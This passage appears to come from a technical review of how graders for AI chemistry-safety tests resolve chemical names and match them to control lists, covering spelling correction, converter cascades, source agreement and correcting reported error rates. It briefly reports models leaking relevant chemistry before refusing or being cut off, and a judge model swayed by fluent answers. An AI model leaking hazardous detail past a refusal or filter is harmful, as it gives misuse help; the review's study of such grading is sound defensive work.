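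An earlier presentation by Sayle, Xie and colleagues, *Improved chemical text mining of patents using infinite dictionaries*, shows the benefits and drawbacks of a looser limit. They searched 50 US patents for the structures of the drugs the patents protect. Some corrections, such as removing a stray space, didn't count towards the limit.

| Correction allowed | Different structures found | Drugs found, out of 50 | Computing time |
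|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,534 | 14 | 3.7 seconds |
| Uncounted corrections only | 4,903 | 18 | 5.5 seconds |
| Up to one further edit | 6,066 | 20 | 130 seconds |
| Up to two further edits | 6,416 | 21 | 2 hours 44 minutes |

The second edit found one more drug and took about 75 times as long. The extra structures may include wrong ones, because the test checked only whether the 50 drugs were among the results.

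### Correction guided by a grammar

A dictionary can't contain every systematic name, so a corrector that relies on one has nothing to compare a new name with. *Improved Chemical Text Mining of Patents with Infinite Dictionaries* (Sayle, Xie and Muresan, 2012) describes CaffeineFix, a program that uses a grammar instead. It corrects names before passing them to a parser, which can be OPSIN or any other.

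CaffeineFix's grammar is a network of states, much like OPSIN's, but the program reads the name one character at a time. When a character doesn't fit, it tries inserting, deleting or substituting one, and drops any path that exceeds the edit limit. It returns only names that are valid under the grammar and close to the original.

Sayle and Lowe illustrate the idea with a toy grammar. A name may start with "bromo", "chloro" or "fluoro" and must end with "methane", "ethane", "propane" or "butane". Given "cloroethane", the program accepts "c" and then finds that only "h" can follow. It inserts "h", and the rest of the name fits, giving "chloroethane". The program never considers the thousands of other strings that are one edit from "cloroethane", because the grammar doesn't allow them.

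A better grammar gives better corrections, but it can still lead to changing the wrong part of a name. For example, CaffeineFix changes "spiro[2.2]hexane" to "spiro[2.3]hexane". The bracketed numbers count the carbon atoms in each ring, excluding the one they share, so [2.2] means five carbons, but "hexane" means six. Changing one digit removes the contradiction, but if "hexane" was the mistake, the writer meant spiro[2.2]pentane, which is three edits away.

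Sayle and Lowe ran the program on 145,473 US patents from the first 28 weeks of 2012. It found about 4.06 million systematic names and corrected 650,005 of them. They then gave OPSIN each of these names before and after correction.

| OPSIN's result | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only after correction | 270,453 | 41.6% |
| Same structure before and after | 181,693 | 28.0% |
| No structure either time | 116,216 | 17.9% |
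| Different structures before and after | 69,864 | 10.7% |
| Structure only before correction | 11,779 | 1.8% |

Sayle and Lowe report that correction increased the number of names OPSIN could read by about 16%. Part of that gain came from finding the names, since OPSIN could already read 263,336 of the misspelled ones without correction. If another program, such as a language model, had already extracted all the names, correction would have increased the number OPSIN could read by about 7.5%.

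Correction changed the structure for 69,864 names, 28% of the corrected names that OPSIN could read both before and after. These names matter most to a grader. Sayle and Lowe judged the overall effect of correction to be very positive, but they had no answer key to show which structure was right. A grader should therefore try the original name first and, if it also tries a correction, keep both structures.

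Spelling correction found about 8% more mentions of names listed in a drug dictionary, compared with 19% more systematic names. It also turned ordinary words into drug names, such as "aspiring" into "aspirin" and "ability" into "Abilify", an antipsychotic. To deal with this, the developers ran an English dictionary through the corrector and blocked the roughly 450 words that it changed into chemical names. A grader that corrects spelling in whole answers needs a similar list, though less so if another program has already marked which words are chemical names.

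*LeadMine* (Lowe and Sayle, 2015) describes a later program that also combines grammars and dictionaries. Developers can trace each match to the grammar or dictionary that produced it, so they know which one to fix after an error.

### Approximate matching in RxNorm

RxNorm, the US drug vocabulary, has its own search for names that don't match exactly. Peters, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2011), in *An Approximate Matching Method for Clinical Drug Names*, describe the original version. It first splits an entry such as "CIPROFLOXACN 500MG TAB" into words and numbers, expands "tab" to "tablet", and looks for a drug name. If it doesn't recognise a word, it tries three repairs in order:

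1. It separates letters from numbers, so "Atripla600" becomes "Atripla" and "600".
2. It completes a shortened name if only one drug fits. It leaves "albut" alone, because that could be albuterol or Albutein.
3. It corrects the spelling of words with at least five letters, using the top suggestion.

The search then ranks the records that contain the drug. The score is the number of words two entries share, divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. "Viagra 100 mg blue pill" and "Viagra 100 mg oral tablet" share three of seven words, which gives 0.43.

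Peters and colleagues tested the search on three sets of entries that had no exact match. The right record came first for 57% to 77% of all entries, depending on the set. The test was demanding because the record usually had to match the strength and form as well as the drug.

Spelling correction helped in only 42 of the 480 cases where the search used it. Many of the words it changed weren't drug names, such as "capsul", which became "capsin". In the set with the most brand names, it often replaced brands missing from RxNorm with different brands. Peters and colleagues intended a person to check the matches.

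The search also drops salt names, so "metoprolol succinate" becomes "metoprolol". A grader has to keep the original text if its control list distinguishes between salts.

RxNorm's search service used to report its spelling corrections. A page from the National Library of Medicine, which runs RxNorm, shows a search for "aspirn" with the comment "Spelling substitution: aspirin for aspirn". The library's *API Changes 202107* (2021) announced a new search engine and the end of these comments. A month later, the service also stopped repeating the query in its reply (*API Changes 202108*, 2021). A program that saves only the reply now has no record that the answer contained a misspelling.

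The new scores are also harder to use as a cut-off. The National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch* page explains that a higher score is better within one set of results, but it gives no scale for comparing scores from different searches.

### Names that look or sound alike

Edit distance can miss names that people confuse by ear. Losec, a stomach-acid medicine, and Lasix, a water pill, are three edits apart, which is a large difference for five-letter names. Americans still confused them, and the manufacturer changed Losec's US name to Prilosec.

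The FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* compares the spelling and sound of two drug names. It can check a name against sources including RxNorm and the FDA's database of approved drugs. According to Mondaq, the FDA's 2014 draft guidance generally averaged the two scores and sorted the results into three levels of similarity, with 49 or less counting as low. RAPS reports that the FDA runs its own comparison even when a company has submitted one, partly because the names of other companies' pending products may be confidential.

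The FDA uses the program to keep confusing drug names off the market. A grader's developers can use the free online version to find similar names in their own dictionary. They could compare each listed drug's names with all the others and mark the close pairs. The grader would then correct a misspelling to a name in a marked pair only with further evidence.

### Language models and unfamiliar names

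A language model can use context that a spelling corrector lacks, but *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, found that all the models tested performed worse on misspelled text.

Even deciding whether a name is misspelled is difficult. Lu and colleagues trained two small language models on correct drug names and artificial misspellings, then tested them on real records. In a set of 1,922 names that weren't in the training data, 40% were misspelled. The better model caught 78% of these misspellings, but 37% of the names it flagged were spelled correctly. An ordinary dictionary checker caught nearly all the misspellings, but more than half of the names it flagged were spelled correctly.

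False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary text, where misspellings are rarer. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar names include 20 misspellings. At the same error rates, the better model would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag about 296 correct names. A corrector that replaced each flagged name with its nearest neighbour would then spoil far more names than it fixed.

Brand names were the hardest to judge. Every method misjudged the same 100 names, including Veozah, a newer medicine for hot flushes, and 99 of the 100 were correctly spelled. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, did worse than the two specialised models on 2,000 names from RxNorm, but it did better than them on most measures when tested on 200 names from the real records.

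Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept a name they should reject. Several models that Mo and colleagues tested treated the made-up name "tablecillin" as a real medicine, so they could also accept a badly garbled chemical name if its ending is intact.

Combining a language model with a database search works better than the search alone. In *RxMap*, Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the active ingredients in a medication entry and compared its list with the result of RxNorm's approximate search. On 22,624 entries from a US health survey, the search alone had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.859. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it to 0.966. The model could interpret entries that the search failed on, such as "BENZONATE" and "SULFAMET".

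RxMap labels a result as high confidence when the model's answer exactly matches the search result. However, the model's prompt includes the search result, so the model may repeat a mistake in it. Some of the remaining errors were chemical near neighbours, such as "vitamin D" for cholecalciferol, or the wrong salt of a drug.

Even the answer key may contain a mistake of this kind. It gives "DIPHEN-ATROP" as diphenhydramine (an antihistamine) with atropine, but the entry more likely refers to diphenoxylate with atropine, a common diarrhoea medicine.

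These studies all concern drug names, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would correct a long systematic name, where a changed digit can look as plausible as the original.

### A correction needs a second source

A grader should treat a corrected name as a guess and check it against evidence that doesn't depend on the misspelled word. If an answer contains "prednisolne" and gives the formula C21H28O5, the writer meant prednisolone, because prednisone is C21H26O5. A correctly spelled mention elsewhere in the answer is also good evidence. Agreement from a second spelling corrector is not good evidence, because it works from the same letters.

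If nothing else in the question or answer supports a correction, the name should stay unresolved, with the possible corrections stored beside it. As with an ambiguous name, the choice between them doesn't matter if every candidate leads to the same verdict.

For each correction, the grader should record the original string, the corrected name, the program that made it, any other equally close candidates, and the evidence for the choice. If a chemist later finds that "prednisolne" was corrected to the wrong drug, the developers can search these records for every other verdict that relied on the same correction.

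## Combining converters in a grader and measuring its errors

A grader must reach a verdict from the structures, warnings and possible corrections it has collected for a name. Published systems do this in quite different ways, and their developers have reported little about how often the verdicts are wrong.

### Systems that look for hazardous substances

*ChemSafetyBench* used an early chain of this kind in 2024. For questions about making a substance, GPT-4o listed every chemical name in the tested model's answer, exactly as written. A program then looked up each name's hazard classes under the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme behind the warning symbols on chemical labels. GPT-4o received the results and scored the answer's safety from 1 to 10.

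The paper doesn't report how many names GPT-4o missed, how many lookups failed or how often human graders agreed with the scores. It also doesn't explain what GPT-4o received when a lookup found nothing. If GPT-4o misses a name or the lookup fails, GPT-4o must rely only on its own knowledge, and the score doesn't show that this happened.

Hazard classes are also a poor substitute for a control list. Ethanol is classed as flammable, for example, but a recipe with ethanol isn't necessarily dangerous. In the main text, GPT-4o weighs the lookup results, while an appendix describes a stricter rule under which any dangerous substance makes the answer dangerous. Under that rule, a warning not to drink bleach would count as dangerous.

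ChemCrow, the agent that plans and runs syntheses, checks structures instead of hazard classes. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe this check in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. The check accepts a SMILES string or a CAS number and looks for the molecule in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and the Australia Group's list. If it finds no match, it measures how similar the molecule is to each listed one and warns if the highest similarity is above 0.35.

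To measure similarity, software breaks each molecule into small overlapping fragments. It divides the number of fragments the two molecules share by the total number of distinct fragments found in either one. If one molecule has 12 fragments, the other has 15 and they share 9, the similarity is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5. A similarity score can't replace a test for a family entry, which sets exact conditions. Homosalate closely resembles the sunscreen ingredients in the imaginary salicylate family, but one ring excludes it. A grader could use similarity to choose cases for a chemist to review, though its developers should first count how many everyday substances the similarity threshold flags.

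ChemCrow's name converter tries a commercial catalogue called chem-space, then PubChem, then OPSIN, and moves on only when a source fails. If the catalogue returns a wrong structure, the converter never queries the other two.

*Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes SciGuard, a program that sits between users and chemistry models. When handling a request, its language model retrieves data from PubChem, hazard databases and legal texts. To test SciGuard, the researchers had a language model score the harmlessness of its answers, and human assessors who scored a subset largely agreed with it. Both scored whole answers, so their agreement doesn't show how often SciGuard looked up the wrong substance. The researchers list misclassifying safe and hazardous substances among the problems that need more study.

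A more recent test keeps identification failures apart from refusals. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked models how to make 282 substances, ranging from harmless to banned. They sorted the responses into five groups:

- clean refusals
- answers
- partial disclosures, in which the model refuses or a safety filter cuts it off, but only after it has revealed relevant chemistry
- responses in which the model says it can't identify the substance
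- confident answers about the wrong substance

The refusal rate covers only clean refusals and answers, so a model gets no credit for caution when it doesn't recognise a name. Readers also need to know how many responses the rate leaves out, because if 300 of 1,000 fall into the other groups, the rate describes only 700.

This test lists a PubChem number for each substance. For each controlled substance, it also lists the authority that controls it, the document, and the type of evidence for the link. A grader's reference list should include the same details.

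### Checking an answer against a reference

Graders also convert names to find out whether an answer is correct. ChemIQ, the test set in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, asks models to name a molecule from its SMILES string. It accepts any name that OPSIN converts to the right molecule, even one that ignores the IUPAC rules on which group takes priority, whereas earlier tests required the exact name in PubChem. However, ChemIQ marks a correct name wrong if OPSIN can't read it.

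The ChemIQ results also show how much a score can depend on finding the answer in the text. DeepSeek R1 often did not use the requested format, and adding a script that searched its responses for the answer raised its score on the 816 questions from 24% to 50%. Most of the gain came from questions about numbers and matching atoms, but names in an unexpected format could cause the same problem.

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides the grading between software and a language model. If a question asks for a structure, the chemistry program RDKit converts the tested model's SMILES string and the reference to canonical form, and the two must match exactly. For answers in words, a language model assigns a score using a reference answer, keywords and marking rules. A partly correct explanation gets at most half marks. An explanation gets nothing if it includes an idea that is in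 neither the question nor the reference, even if the idea is true. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the grading model may be too harsh or too lenient on correct reasoning that differs from the reference.

Bran and colleagues found a clearer grading error when they used GPT-4 to compare ChemCrow's answers with those GPT-4 gave without tools. GPT-4 rated the answers given without tools higher, mostly because they were fluent and looked complete, while expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's for their accuracy. Newer models may grade better, but it still makes sense to compare structures with software and use a model only to interpret the text.

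### A cascade of converters

A cascade is a series of converters ordered from most to least reliable. The parser comes first, followed by a curated database, a local copy of PubChem and a language model. The language model comes last because models still often get structures wrong, even for common names. The ten models that Hu and colleagues tested wrote the right SMILES string for only 29.4% to 56.6% of common names.

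Searching local copies is quick, so the grader can run the parser on every name and look it up in both databases instead of stopping at the first structure it gets. This catches cases such as methanophenazine, the natural product whose name a parser can misread as a systematic one. A difference between the parser's structure and the database's indicates a problem.

The language model handles only the remaining names. It proposes a better name instead of a structure, and the new name goes back to the start of the cascade. The table uses invented database results to show how this could work if aspirin were on the control list.

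| Name in the answer | Parser | Curated database | PubChem copy | Model's proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-acetoxybenzoic acid | Aspirin | Aspirin | Aspirin | Not needed | Listed |
| Ecotrin | Nothing | Nothing | Aspirin | Not needed | Listed, from one source |
| salicylic acid | Salicylic acid | Salicylic acid | Salicylic acid | Not needed | Not listed |
| asprin | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "aspirin" | Listed if other evidence supports the correction |
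| Placeholdin (invented) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None | Unresolved |

The grader should report "not listed" only after it has compared an accepted structure with the list. If the converters return several structures for a name, the grader can keep them all. *EnzymeMap*, a database of enzyme reactions, does this with results from PubChem and OPSIN. If the structures lead to different verdicts, the grader marks the name as disputed and sends it to a chemist.

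### How much agreement is worth

In *A new semi-automated workflow for chemical data retrieval and quality checking* (2018), Gadaleta, Lombardo and colleagues scored the agreement between sources. Their program cleans up data for models that predict chemical properties. It looks up each substance's name and CAS number in both the NCI resolver and the CompTox dashboard. These lookups return up to four structures. The score is the number of structures that agree, minus 0.2 for each that differs.

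Four matching structures score 4, and three matches with one missing score 3. The program accepts both. Three matches and one different structure score 2.8, and the program flags the record for a further check. It gives a score of zero and rejects the record if more structures differ than agree or if the two CAS lookups disagree. Gadaleta and colleagues are stricter about CAS numbers because typing errors and variant spellings affect CAS numbers less than names.

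The program was tested on three collections. Records that needed a check went first to PubChem and another database, then to a person if necessary.

| Collection | Records | Accepted at first | Sent for a check | Rejected at first | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 668 | 607 (91%) | 47 | 14 | 652 (98%) |
| Industrial chemicals of very high concern | 913 | 256 (28%) | 115 | 542 | 335 (37%) |
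| Chemicals with water-solubility data | 5,761 | 4,635 (80%) | 639 | 487 | 5,014 (87%) |

Many of the rejected industrial chemicals were mixtures or inorganic substances, which the prediction models couldn't use anyway, but 394 had missing or conflicting structures. People building a data set can leave out such records, whereas a grader would have to treat them as unresolved. A grader tested only on medicines may therefore fail far more often on industrial chemicals.

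The program also ignored spatial arrangement, so it treated betamethasone and dexamethasone, two different steroid medicines, as the same compound. A grader has to standardise structures in the way the control list requires before it counts them as agreeing.

Requiring more converters to agree makes the accepted structures more reliable but leaves more names unresolved. Müller measured this with MoleculeResolver, which queries up to nine services. As he required more services to agree, precision rose and recall for names fell roughly in a straight line. Searching several names for the same substance raised recall by more than 10% and lowered precision slightly. A grader can search both names when an answer gives a brand name and a generic name, provided the text makes clear that they mean the same drug.

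Agreement between sources is weak evidence that a structure is correct if one source copied from the other. Suppose two databases each have the wrong structure for 5% of 10,000 names. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong for about 25 names, and they will rarely give the same wrong structure. If the second database copied 80% of its records from the first, both will be wrong for about 405 names and will give the same wrong structure for 400 of them. A grader that counted the databases as two votes would accept those 400 wrong structures with extra confidence.

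Some of these sources aren't independent of each other. Müller reports that CAS Common Chemistry, CompTox and PubChem exchange data, and that the NCI resolver includes ChemSpider. The resolver also runs OPSIN, so if the two agree on a systematic name, the grader may be counting OPSIN's answer twice. A language model that has searched PubChem isn't independent of PubChem either.

Developers can check for shared errors by running every source on names with known structures and counting how often two sources return the same wrong structure. If two sources share many errors, the grader should count them as one vote. A parser and a curated database make a better pair, because the parser builds the structure from the name and the database retrieves a stored record.

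### From step rates to missed substances

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose the answers in a test name 50 listed substances. The grader extracts 95% of the names, converts 90% of the extracted names correctly, and matches 98% of the correct structures to the list. It then finds 50 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 42 listed substances, and misses about 8.

If the grader also wrongly reports 1% of the 950 unlisted substances as listed, that adds about 10 false positives. It then reports about 51 substances as listed, of which 42 are, so its precision is about 82%. This total is close to the true total of 50 only because the false positives nearly offset the listed substances it missed.

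The calculation also shows where to improve the grader. It would find about two more listed substances if the conversion rate rose from 90% to 95%, but only one more if the list comparison were perfect. Developers should measure each rate on the names that the previous step handled correctly. Otherwise, multiplying the rates can give the wrong result, because an unusual name may be hard both to extract and to convert.

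Precision falls quickly when listed substances are rare. With 10 listed substances among the 1,000, the same grader would find about 8 and still report about 10 false positives, for a precision of 46%. The chance of a false positive also rises with the number of substances an answer names. If each harmless answer names ten unlisted substances, about 10% of harmless answers will contain at least one false positive.

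How the grader handles unresolved names matters even more. In the example, the converters fail on 95 of the 950 names they receive. Suppose they return no structure for any of those 95, and about 5 of the 95 belong to listed substances.

| Treatment of the 95 unresolved names | Reported as listed | Correctly reported | Listed substances missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 51 | 42 | 8 |
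| Count them as listed | 146 | 47 | 3 |
| Report them separately | 51, plus 95 unresolved | 42 | 3, with 5 more among the unresolved |

Counting unresolved names as safe hides 5 of the 8 misses. Counting them as listed nearly triples the reported total, and about two-thirds of the reports are then wrong. If the grader reports the 95 unresolved names separately, a chemist can review them and recover the 5 listed substances. The other 3 misses are harder to recover because they aren't among the unresolved names.

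The example assumes that listed substances are as easy to convert as unlisted ones. If the converters converted only 70% of the listed substances, the grader would find about 33 and miss 17. The overall conversion rate would still be 90% if 91% of the unlisted substances were converted, so developers need to measure the two groups separately.

### Correcting the reported rate

If developers know how often the grader errs, they can estimate the true rate of listed substances from the rate it reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula uses the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of listed substances that it reports, and its specificity, which is the share of unlisted substances that it does not report.

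True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the reported rate is the true positives plus the false positives, and solving for the true rate gives the formula. In the example, the reported rate is 5.14%, the sensitivity 83.8% and the specificity 99%, so the formula gives 0.0414 ÷ 0.828, or 5%, which is the correct figure.

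Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled cases, and small errors in those estimates can have a large effect. If the specificity in the example were 98% instead of 99%, the same reported rate would mean 38 listed substances instead of 50. At 95%, it would mean about 2. Sensitivity estimates can also be rough. If chemists know of 50 listed substances and the grader finds 42, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

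*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction doesn't help with a reported rate of zero either. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a model that judged transaction agents, concludes that such a result sets no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If a grader never reports a listed substance, the tested model may be very careful, or the grader's list comparison may be broken.

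The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for all the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this limitation for its own correction. The researchers checked GPT-5.4's judgments on 164 pairs of review comments and applied the resulting error rates to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is risky for a chemistry grader because the tested models may favour different kinds of names.

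Another method in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* starts from the true rate in a hand-checked sample and adjusts it. Suppose chemists find listed substances in 6% of the sampled answers, while the grader finds them in 5% of the same answers and 5.5% of the remaining ones. With full weight on the grader's results, the estimate is 6% plus the 0.5-percentage-point difference between the grader's two rates, or 6.5%. Developers would need a new hand-checked sample for each tested model, but they wouldn't have to assume that the grader makes the same errors on every model.

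### A test set for each type of name

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which names cause the errors. ChemIDBench, a test set built by Saadi and Wang, is a useful example to follow because it gives every molecule as a trivial name, a systematic name and a SMILES string. Any difference between the scores for the three forms therefore comes from the form rather than the choice of molecules. Saadi and Wang started with 3,025 molecules approved as drugs. Removing salts, mixtures, duplicates and invalid structures left 1,553, and further checks left 896.

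A grader's test set should put back the salts and mixtures, since control lists often cover them. It also needs names that should not produce a match. The examples below use an imaginary list that covers aspirin and its salts.

| Type of name | Example | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid | Listed |
| Trivial name | acetylsalicylic acid | Listed |
| Combination brand | Excedrin | Three substances, one of them listed |
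| Abbreviation | ASA, in advice about headaches | Listed |
| Salt | sodium acetylsalicylate | Listed |
| Misspelling with no other clue | asprin | Unresolved, with aspirin as a candidate |
| Similar name | salicylic acid | Not listed |
| Invented name | Placeholdin | Unresolved |

Developers can use a list of ordinary medicines like this one to test the whole grader without writing any hazardous answers. They still have to check the entries of the real list separately.

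The correct structures should come from a source that the grader doesn't use. If both the correct structures and the grader rely on PubChem, the grader will reproduce PubChem's errors and still get full marks. Müller suspects that PubChem has influenced many supposedly independent collections, so a different website may not be an independent source. For medicines, developers can use the structures and systematic names in WHO's lists. For two of his four test sets, Müller removed every name that OPSIN could convert, so those sets show how well the databases handle names that OPSIN can't.

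The test set needs enough names of each type to measure the grader's accuracy on that type. If the grader converts 90 of 100 brand names correctly, its true rate for brand names is probably between 83% and 94%. With only ten brand names, the range would be too wide to be of much use.

Developers then have to weight the results by how often each type of name occurs in real answers. Suppose a grader converts 98% of systematic names, 95% of trivial and generic names, 80% of brand names and 60% of codes and abbreviations. If these types make up 20%, 60%, 15% and 5% of the names in a model's answers, the grader converts about 92% of them overall. If a second model uses them in proportions of 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%, the grader converts about 84%. Developers who published only the first figure would overstate how well the grader works on the second model.

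The names should also appear inside written answers, with bold type, lists and line breaks, because a list of bare names doesn't test extraction. Checking a random sample of real answers would find few of the misses. In the example of 1,000 substances, the grader reports about 949 as unlisted or never extracts them, and only 8 of these are listed. A chemist who checked 100 of the 949 at random would find fewer than one of those 8 on average. Developers can get a better estimate of the grader's sensitivity by mixing in prepared answers that name substances on the test list.

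### A mention is not usable help

A match shows only that an answer mentioned a listed substance. If aspirin were on the list, "I can't help you with aspirin" and "Keep aspirin away from children" would both match. Suppose 100 answers mention a listed substance, and 45 are refusals, 40 give safety advice and 15 give instructions for misuse. All 100 matches can be correct, but only the 15 answers with misuse instructions could count as harmful help.

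*ChemSafetyBench* used handwritten rules to detect refusal phrases and had GPT-4o score each answer's quality separately from its safety. The judge can't rely on refusal phrases alone and has to read the whole response, because the partial disclosures in *onepot-Bench 0* include responses that end in a refusal after the model has given away relevant chemistry.

An answer can also give help without naming the substance. If someone asks how much aspirin to take and the model replies "two tablets every six hours", the reply contains no name to extract. The template for *ChemSafetyBench*'s safety judge includes the answer but not the question. A grader should extract names from both the question and the answer and record where each one appeared, so that it doesn't count a name in the question as something the model revealed.

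Instructions that wouldn't work are not usable help either, even if they name the right substance. Recognising them takes chemical knowledge, and the judge that Bran and colleagues tested was swayed by fluent writing. Chemists should therefore also review a sample of these verdicts, without seeing the result of the list check, so that a match doesn't influence them.
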